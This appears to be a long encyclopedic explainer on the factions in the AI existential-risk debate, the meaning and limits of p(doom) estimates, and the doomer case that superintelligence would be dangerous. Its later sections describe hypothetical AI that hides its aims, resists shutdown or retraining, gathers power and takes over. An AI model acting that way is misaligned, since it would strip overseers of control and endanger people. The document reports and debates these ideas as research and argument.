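# Doomer, centrist and effective-accelerationist positions on existential risk from AI

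## Where the labels come from and whom they cover

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. People disagree widely about how large the risk is, and journalists and participants in the debate commonly sort them into camps. Doomers think such a catastrophe is likely. Effective accelerationists, who shorten their name to "e/acc", want AI developed as fast as possible and think the risk is negligible or worth taking. A looser group in between, who can conveniently be called centrists, think the probability of catastrophe is substantial but below 50% and that human choices can lower it.

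The argument is mostly about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some people think the danger begins a little earlier. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained such a model could run millions of copies of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

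Kaste's report for the American broadcaster NPR, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, treats the worry as a simple logical problem, that people who build something smarter than themselves need a way to keep it on their side. Researchers call this problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems on data instead of writing out their rules, so they cannot simply look up what a system is aiming at. NPR (2025) reports that some of those who warn of catastrophe say the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder. A misaligned system that could outthink its supervisors might hide its aims, resist correction and take control of things people need to live. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists misuse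 by bad actors, the destabilising of democracy, and humans losing control of the world economy as other routes to catastrophe.

### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" was in use before people applied it to AI. Wikipedia's *Doomer* describes it as a term that arose mainly online for people who had almost given up hope over dangers such as climate change, peak oil and overpopulation. It reached a general audience through commentary on a 2019 *New Yorker* essay in which the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that climate catastrophe could no longer be averted.

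AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes at least three meanings of "doomer" as applied to AI. It can mean someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, a view that many AI researchers and heads of AI laboratories hold. It can mean someone who thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Or it can mean someone who thinks extinction is inevitable and prevention pointless, an attitude familiar from arguments about climate but one that few people hold about AI. A workable definition is someone who thinks catastrophe is about as likely as not, or more likely, if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods.

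Most people who say "doomer" mean it as an insult, but some use it of themselves. Liron Shapira, who runs a newsletter called AI Doom Debates, describes himself as an AI doomer, though an interviewee quoted by TechTarget had never heard anyone in AI safety do so. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word for a different reason: a label makes a belief part of who someone is, and then creates opposing tribes. Saying "given the evidence I have, I believe X", the post argues, leaves a person free to change their mind.

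Several people have proposed replacements, but none has caught on. Rob Bensinger suggested sorting people by their p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. He would call those below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Nevin Freeman looked for a substitute and settled on "AI prepper", which a commenter in the discussion *What's in a name* found unconvincing. For the other side, the same commenter preferred "AI risk skeptics" to "AI optimists" because two optimists can hold very different positions.

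### Effective accelerationism and the unnamed middle

The origin of e/acc is much easier to date. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the term to Twitter posts of 31 May and 1 June 2022, including one in which a user said he or she had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". A newsletter published the same day defined e/acc as an effort to make a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, so that consciousness could flourish. The next day a founder writing as Beff Jezos said more bluntly that engineers had had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" trying to become the gatekeepers of AI. The name combines "accelerationism", which came from the British philosopher Nick Land's theories of capitalism, with a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes.

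Effective accelerationists mocked their opponents before they had a doctrine. In a live conversation transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders bonded while "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on people who, as they saw it, wanted to control others' lives. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Jezos admitted the first announcement was partly a joke, and that the movement was clearer about its enemies than its programme. The movement called those enemies "decels", short for decelerationists. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

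Jezos and another pseudonymous founder of e/acc, Bayeslord, repeatedly said that they supported work on alignment, although the movement is usually portrayed as dismissive of safety. Bayeslord called such work valuable "reliability engineering", and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". They opposed letting fear determine the pace of AI development.

"Accelerationist" is broader than "e/acc" and covers anyone who favours faster AI development. An investor can want fewer rules for AI without accepting the e/acc founders' philosophy, which *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases on thermodynamics.

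The centrist group has no founder, manifesto or founding post, and few of its members call themselves centrists. Outsiders give them the label, usually because their views fit neither of the other groups.

### 2023

Until late 2022 the argument took place mainly on specialist forums and among a small number of researchers. The success of ChatGPT, released that November, brought it to a wider public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than a thousand people signed at first, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and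 Microsoft had not signed. Yudkowsky thought a pause was not enough, and wrote in *TIME* that the dangers might require destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did leaders at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The statement didn't commit anyone to slowing down, so OpenAI's leaders could agree with Bengio that the danger was real while declining the remedy he had endorsed in March. Much of the later confusion about who counts as a doomer starts from that combination of views.

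The reaction came quickly. According to The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists found it strange and disheartening that technologists were so timid about their own invention. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were among those drawn to e/acc, and some sympathisers added the tag to their online names. Each side also began to attribute the other's position to self-interest. Some onlookers suspected the large laboratories of seeking regulation that would protect them from competitors. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the factions from that year, reports a suspicion that the pause was meant to help Musk's planned laboratory catch up.

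### Two maps of the camps

In September 2026 the news agency AFP described "warring camps" and a cautious middle. In its article, published in South Africa by eNCA as *Doomers and boosters* (2026), the doomers are Amodei, Bengio, Yudkowsky, the former Google researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the pause letter. The accelerationists are Andreessen, Tan, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. The companies OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon make up the middle. AFP says they talk about safety while keeping on good terms with Washington, and that OpenAI speaks to AI's dangers "while still accelerating".

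*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, which is older, sorts people by what they believe. Its "doomers" think humanity is almost certainly doomed, often with a p(doom) above 95%. The author at first attributed this to a belief that intelligence has a "secret sauce", and that once an AI acquires it, the AI will suddenly surpass humans and every safety method tested on weaker systems will fail. A commenter replied that Connor Leahy, one of the two doomers named, is worried because he thinks there is no missing secret ingredient and more data and computing power will be enough. The author accepted the point and added very short timelines (forecasts that such AI is close) as a separate reason for reaching the same conclusion.

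"Worriers" find several routes to catastrophe credible but are less sure of any one of them. Their probability estimates range from below 0.1% to above 90%, and the author guesses that they make up most of the people working on AI safety and policy. "Dismissers" think existential risk should play no part in policy, for very different reasons. Some expect dangerous AI to be very far off, or to arrive so gradually that society will adjust. Others think alignment will be easy, or that every proposed remedy would be worse than the risk. A few would not much mind if AI replaced humanity.

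The two maps agree on Yudkowsky and on little else. AFP counts Bengio among the doomers, but the forum post recommends his writing as an introduction to the worriers' view. AFP defines its middle group by a corporate stance, which a company can adopt whatever its executives privately expect, while the forum post defines its middle by belief, so broadly that it includes people whose estimates differ a thousandfold. The dismissers include people who aren't accelerationists, such as those who think talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is doing now, many of whom want more regulation. The forum's map is more useful for understanding why people disagree, and AFP's for understanding who is lobbying whom.

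### People who do not fit

Whether Amodei counts as a doomer depends on whether the word means taking extinction seriously or expecting it, which he plainly does not, and "centrist" fits him better. AFP counts him as a doomer, and Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts his warning that AI could wipe out humanity with Huang's reply that this is nonsense. But Amodei's first piece of advice in his January 2026 essay is to "avoid doomerism". He means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risk. He favours limited rules now and stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows. He also leads a company that builds some of the most advanced AI in the world, which his critics call hypocrisy.

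LeCun is grouped with the accelerationists because he has spent years calling warnings of existential danger overblown. Believing that the risk is small goes naturally with wanting faster development but does not require it, as a public debate in 2023 showed. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. LeCun expected engineers to solve the problems as they came up. Mitchell doubted that AI could pose such a threat in the near term and was more concerned about disinformation and lost jobs.

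AFP's map leaves out Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who would be hard to place on it. He wants fast progress in defensive technology, as an accelerationist would, but he worries about other technology and does not want it developed quickly.

These cases are awkward because the labels mix three questions: how likely catastrophe is, how fast AI will advance, and what anyone should do about it. An answer to one does not settle the others. Doomers and accelerationists often agree that AGI is close but disagree about what follows. Two worried people with the same p(doom) may disagree about whether to build more advanced systems, because one thinks only those systems will give researchers the tools to solve alignment and the other thinks building them is the danger. AISafety.info similarly objects that "doomer" conflates an estimate with a policy. Bensinger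 accordingly proposed separate words for people's views on whether and when to build AGI.

### Those who reject the frame

Some critics reject both the hopeful and the fearful stories about AI. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but think both stories mislead policymakers. They object that both present superintelligence as inevitable, when whether to build it is a political choice. They also distrust calculations that multiply the chance of extinction by countless future generations, because even a 1% chance, which is only somebody's judgement, would then outweigh any present concern, including human rights.

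The charge of treating superintelligence as destiny fits some technology executives but applies poorly to the people who asked for a pause, since they wanted governments to make a political choice about whether to proceed. The objection to the arithmetic works against arguments based on future generations, but a person who sees a one-in-ten chance that everyone now alive will be killed has reason enough for alarm without counting anyone unborn.

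Molly White's *Effective obfuscation* makes a related complaint about both effective altruism and e/acc. She argues that both assume AGI is imminent, and that the prospect of ruin or universal cures draws attention away from underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divides the field into doomsayers, reformers concerned with present injustice, and "warriors" who speak of national security and competition with China. It describes the quarrel as a contest over power and resources, and largely sides with the reformers. McQue's guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), also rejects the idea of two opposing sides and instead describes a range of competing voices.

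Attention is limited, and the harms White lists do not depend on any forecast. But these critics still have to make some forecasts. The Schneier essay relies on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects existential dangers to become visible slowly enough for society to change course. Yudkowsky expects the opposite, and examining the motives on either side will not show whether he or Brooks is right.

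## What an estimate of the probability of doom measures

A p(doom) is a person's degree of belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% is about as confident of catastrophe as they would be of drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. Nobody has calculated the figure from past cases, because there haven't been any.

The term "p(doom)" seems to go back to May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, was writing about the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom), and suggested that frightening people was good marketing. In 2010 he used the term again to warn that an organisation seeking donations to save the world was a poor source for the odds. One later search found no further public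 use until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who may have coined it independently, used it in a written discussion with MIRI.

The term p(doom) became more widely used in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about AI. That December the *New York Times* called it a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026) quotes this description in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and denies that p(doom) is a statistic.

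### Event, period and condition

A listener learns little from a p(doom) unless the speaker also specifies the event, the period and any conditions. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that the term can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or, if someone builds superintelligence, shortly afterwards. People can disagree about the first because they disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI, and about the last because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

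The definition of "doom" causes the most confusion, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on LessWrong, notes that two people may give the same figure when one imagines AI taking humans apart for their atoms and the other imagines a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies. People who expect the same outcome may also give different figures. A commenter on King's essay imagines Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5%. Both think humanity will probably lose control, and neither is much worried about extinction. But Bob takes "doom" to mean extinction and considers losing control an acceptable trade-off, so Alice wrongly concludes that he expects humans to stay in charge.

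Defining an event broadly can also make an estimate for a short period look alarming. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally within a year. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him as including not only death or enslavement but also collateral damage such as a major war, so his figure is not a 20% chance of extinction.

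The table gives twelve well-known estimates. A dash means the figure circulates without that detail, and "old" marks estimates more than a year old as of December 2026.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom", undefined | – | – | Undated |
| Nate Soares | Near certainty, put in words | Everyone dies | – | Someone builds superintelligence by methods like today's | 2025 (old) |
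| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% | "Doom", undefined | – | – | April 2025 (old) |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | "Doom", undefined | – | Someone builds superintelligence | October 2026 |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50%, depending on the definition | Humanity dooms itself and AI plays a causal part | – | – | October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – | September 2025 (old) |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | About a decade for human-level AI to arrive | None; the figure allows for AI falling short | July 2023 (old) |
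| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%; over 50% on his own impression | Extinction | – | – | June 2024 (old) |
| Vitalik Buterin | 12%; at least 9% | "Doom"; extinction | –; by 2050 | – | August 2025 (old) |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years, to September 2036 | – | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | – | – | April 2024 (old) |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | "Doom", undefined | – | – | March 2024 (old) |

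The dates given for LeCun's and Andreessen's figures are those of press reports. LeCun explained his figure by saying that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Soares's entry comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The book's title is a conditional forecast, and it is a better guide to Yudkowsky's view than the 95% alone because he dislikes the practice of quoting a p(doom).

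Only Hubinger's estimate and Buterin's second one have both a definite event and a date, so ranking the twelve people by their percentages would be a mistake. Irving's 50% is conditional on someone building superintelligence, while Bengio's 20% includes a substantial chance that AI does not reach human level within the decade. The top of Aaronson's range is ten times the bottom, which he attributes to the meaning of "doom".

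The old figures may no longer reflect the views of the people who gave them. The writer Liam Robins published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and had raised it to 17.42% about a year later (Robins, 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). The two decimal places make his arithmetic easy to follow, but nobody knows the inputs that precisely.

### How some of the figures break down

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, published more careful probability estimates in April 2023, after people misunderstood some he had given on a podcast. He gave separate probabilities for events that others lump together, and in each one he accounted for the efforts he expected people to make to avoid disaster.

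He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, meaning that the world ends up governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. Of this, 15 percentage points came from systems built by humans and 7 from smarter systems built later by AI. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. His broadest figure, 46%, was for humanity somehow ruining its future irreversibly within those ten years. It is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo.

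Days later a newspaper headline reported that Christiano saw a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom". That is close to his broadest figure, but a reader who took it as his estimate of extinction would overstate that estimate by a factor of at least two and a half. By "most humans" in his 20% figure he meant more than half of them, and he thought many people might survive a takeover because the AI systems cared about them a little. He also warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and asked readers to treat the numbers as good to half a significant figure.

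His estimates also changed considerably with the condition. He put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50% instead of 15% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, although he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent possibility. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he made a conditional statement without a percentage. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects that if humanity builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, humanity will permanently lose control of it, and in that case most people could die.

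Hinton has given two numbers for a different reason. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. The adjusted figure is generally better for deciding what to do, since disagreement from able people is evidence. But someone averaging expert opinions needs the unadjusted figure, because averaging Hinton's adjusted figure with his colleagues' estimates would count their opinions twice. Hinton also looks like a doomer if a journalist quotes the unadjusted figure and like a centrist if the journalist quotes the adjusted one.

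In July 2023, Bengio explained how he had arrived at his estimate of about 20%. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two probabilities gives more than 25%, so some other factor, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails, must have lowered the total. An estimate like this can go out of date even if its author's view of the danger stays the same. If Bengio raised the first probability from 50% to 90% and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 20% to 36%.

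Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave his figure in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Shendruk quotes this correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". She may have confused the two posts. Her version makes the claim much stronger, because a 10% risk spread evenly over the ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

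### How timelines and horizons change the total

Two people can agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence would be and still report very different totals. Suppose, for simplicity, that superintelligence is the only route to catastrophe, that any catastrophe follows soon after it arrives, and that the danger is the same whenever it arrives. Then

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(superintelligence by that date) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence).

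Let Ana and Ben both put the last term at 40%. Ana thinks superintelligence is close, and Ben thinks it is probably decades away.

| | Superintelligence by 2036 | Catastrophe by 2036 | Superintelligence by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 36% | 95% | 38% |
| Ben | 15% | 6% | 80% | 32% |

Ana's estimate for the next ten years is six times Ben's, but their estimates for the century are nearly the same. Ben can also tell one interviewer 6% and another 32% without changing his mind, if the first means the next ten years and the second means the century. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's essay describes people like Ben, who doubt that current language models will lead to AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align. They may therefore give a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

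The same arithmetic limits what anyone can infer from a total probability. Hubinger's "more than 10%" implies a risk of more than 11% given superintelligence if he thinks superintelligence is 90% likely within the decade, but more than 40% if he thinks it is 25% likely. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so dropping the condition from his 50% estimate would probably not lower it much.

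The example leaves out the extra time researchers would have to work on alignment if superintelligence arrived late. Given that time, Ben might reasonably put the conditional risk below Ana's. When superintelligence will arrive is a separate dispute among the positions.

People also differ over whether their estimates account for how humanity will respond to the danger. Someone can have a low p(doom) because they think AI is harmless, or because they think it is extremely dangerous but trust governments to slow it down in time. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on such forecasts gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone were sure of diverting it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but people would still need to divert it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post collecting his complaints about the term, suggests giving at least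 two figures, one for building superintelligence soon with present techniques and one that takes everything into account. A commenter objects that developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so listeners may mistake the first figure for a forecast of what will happen.

### Objections to giving a number

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would show more about how they think the problem works, but the question is also ambiguous. Commenters on the LessWrong post asked whose policy he meant and how much a policy would have to reduce the risk to count as preventing extinction.

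King thinks people worried about AI should drop the term. He objects that it is ambiguous, that it has become a sign of group membership, and that most people find explicit probabilities odd. In his view, attaching a probability to a claim that already sounds odd makes both easier to dismiss. He recommends spelling out the event for listeners who are comfortable with probability, and using ordinary language such as "it's risky" for everyone else. This is mostly advice about persuasion. Stating the event, period and condition removes the ambiguity without giving up the number.

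Shendruk's more basic complaint is that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters base the chance of rain on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of aviation data. They have nothing comparable for AI catastrophe, so the estimates rest on experts' reputations instead of data. She is right that these numbers are judgements, and Christiano says much the same of his own. She also argues that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and always been wrong. This argument is weaker, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so people would find only failed predictions whether the risk was large or small.

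The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but the comparisons people propose for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, don't show whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for a missing record. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact big enough to wreck civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones and use physics to work out how much dust a large one would raise. No such theory covers technical progress and how governments respond to it.

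That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot support it, using a thought experiment about two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but the second never answers below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. This is a serious problem for anyone defending an estimate of 1%. It matters less for estimates of 30% or 50%, because a forecaster who habitually gave such odds to very rare events would soon have a visibly bad record. Against these higher estimates, the argument depends on the claim that skill at forecasting elections or wars does not carry over to AI catastrophe.

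They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decisions, but they worry that governments will restrict what people may do on the basis of guesses that vary by orders of magnitude. Estimates varied that much even among the informed participants in a large forecasting tournament in 2022. They also doubt that officials know what to do with the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Axios, by contrast, says that hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

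### The case for stating one anyway

Policy decisions require a judgment about the probability even when nobody states one. A government that adopts or rejects a costly safety measure is acting on an assumption about whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies ought to make sense whether the risk is high or low.

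Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people who want the state to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof, so unsupported high estimates need more scrutiny than unsupported low ones. This principle concerns when government may use its power, so a person can accept it and still think a rough estimate of 10% is good enough reason to change careers or delay a product. The principle is less convincing where inaction could also lead to other people's deaths.

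Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that words such as "negligible" and "very unlikely" also express probabilities, but less clearly than numbers do. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what such phrases meant, their answers varied widely. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also thinks numbers make it easier to see how evidence should change people's minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If it happened, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to one in a thousand. The worrier expects such an attack, so his estimate would rise only to 10.2%.

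The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The error helps Hickman's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had just said "negligible".

Her evidence that forecasting works is less helpful here, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters do well in geopolitics. She points to Metaculus users, who put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened, while some commentators were still ruling it out. The two sides are closer on AI than their titles suggest, because both want forecasts of nearer events that people can check, such as progress in AI's abilities. A good record on those would show that someone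 understands how fast AI is moving, but it would be weaker evidence that they know whether people can keep control of it.

Liron Shapira, who asks guests on his show for their p(doom), defends the question, though he concedes that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests either give a figure far outside that range or dispute the use of probability at all. When he hosted Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark said over 90% and Ball said under 0.1%. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

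## The doomer argument that catastrophe is the likely result

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the fullest case that superintelligence would kill everyone. They say in an online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, that they wrote the book to cover their entire core argument, which is roughly as follows. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them, so they don't choose what the systems aim at. Greater intelligence does not bring human values with it. Almost any aim gives an AI reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. A superintelligence that fought humanity for control would win. Humanity would not recover from losing, so nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

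The book concludes from this that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case that MIRI published in 2025, predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and he wants superintelligence eventually because he sees no other way for humanity to settle other solar systems.

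### Developers do not choose an AI's aims

A large language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, which start out roughly random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly has the model predict text, measures the error, and adjusts each number in the direction that would have reduced it. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks or giving answers people like. Nobody writes an aim into the model at any stage, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow these systems.

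Rewarding good behaviour does not determine the motive behind it. A model that cares about helping people and one that cares about approval might give the same answers throughout training, and would differ only when they could win approval without helping. The book compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but they evolved a taste for sugar and sex instead of a settled wish for descendants, and can now satisfy those tastes with sweeteners and contraceptives.

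The comparison is loose, because nobody inspected or corrected the results of natural selection, whereas developers can test a model thousands of times, notice that it flatters users, and train it again. But as a commenter on *The Problem* points out, ChatGPT flattered people even after OpenAI had trained and instructed it not to, and after it had passed internal tests. The example supports the claim that developers don't reliably get the aims they want, but it doesn't show that the difference between the aims they want and the aims they get is big enough to be fatal.

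The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI could have thoroughly alien motives and still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. It would have to behave well in the situations it actually met, and developers could also restrict what it could do. Yudkowsky worries that the inputs that matter most include the first real opportunity to take over, which nobody can safely rehearse.

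### Intelligence does not bring human values with it

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding actions that lead to an outcome, and that skill does not determine which outcome the AI pursues. The usual illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker considers most doomer scenarios preposterous, starting with that one. He had argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that an AI brilliant enough to remake the world would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand what its makers wanted.

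Doomers expect an AI to understand what people want, but think it could still pursue something else, much as people use contraception despite knowing that natural selection favoured reproduction.

Today's language models pose a harder problem for doomers, because developers train them on a vast amount of human writing and the models might learn human decency from it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, since it is only the claim that intelligence can go with inhuman goals, not that it usually will. Doomers must therefore also claim that training will not produce values close enough to human ones. Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin* sets a low bar for "close enough". He doesn't require exact human values or provable safety, but he thinks existing techniques would not even reliably stop a powerful AI from killing everyone. If ordinary decency would clear that bar, he has to explain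 why a model would lose its decency as it became superintelligent.

### Power as a means to almost any end

Suppose a robot's only aim is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, computing power and freedom from interference might help it too. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. *The Problem* applies this to retraining, arguing that a human who tries to change an AI's goal is an obstacle to that AI.

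Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something. In his view, people associate intelligence with domination because competition shaped their own species, and an engineered system has no such history. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces a November interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Yudkowsky would agree with the book's answer that it does not, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from desires. But an AI could seek power without desiring it for its own sake, just as people open bank accounts because they are useful.

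In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, and the two argued in print through the autumn. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, which is below the doomer range, but he defends many of the doomers' premises. According to Robbins (2026), whose satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* goes through the quarrel point by point, Alexander holds that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. An unintended goal and enough skill at planning would lead to instrumental convergence, without anything like human ambition.

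Pinker also objects that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. He adds that the abilities tend to rise together, and that the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either.

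Alexander's argument is stronger than Pinker's. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing simple questions, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could answer them, and, as Alexander notes, an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A machine could also surpass people at every task that matters, whether or not intelligence is a single quantity.

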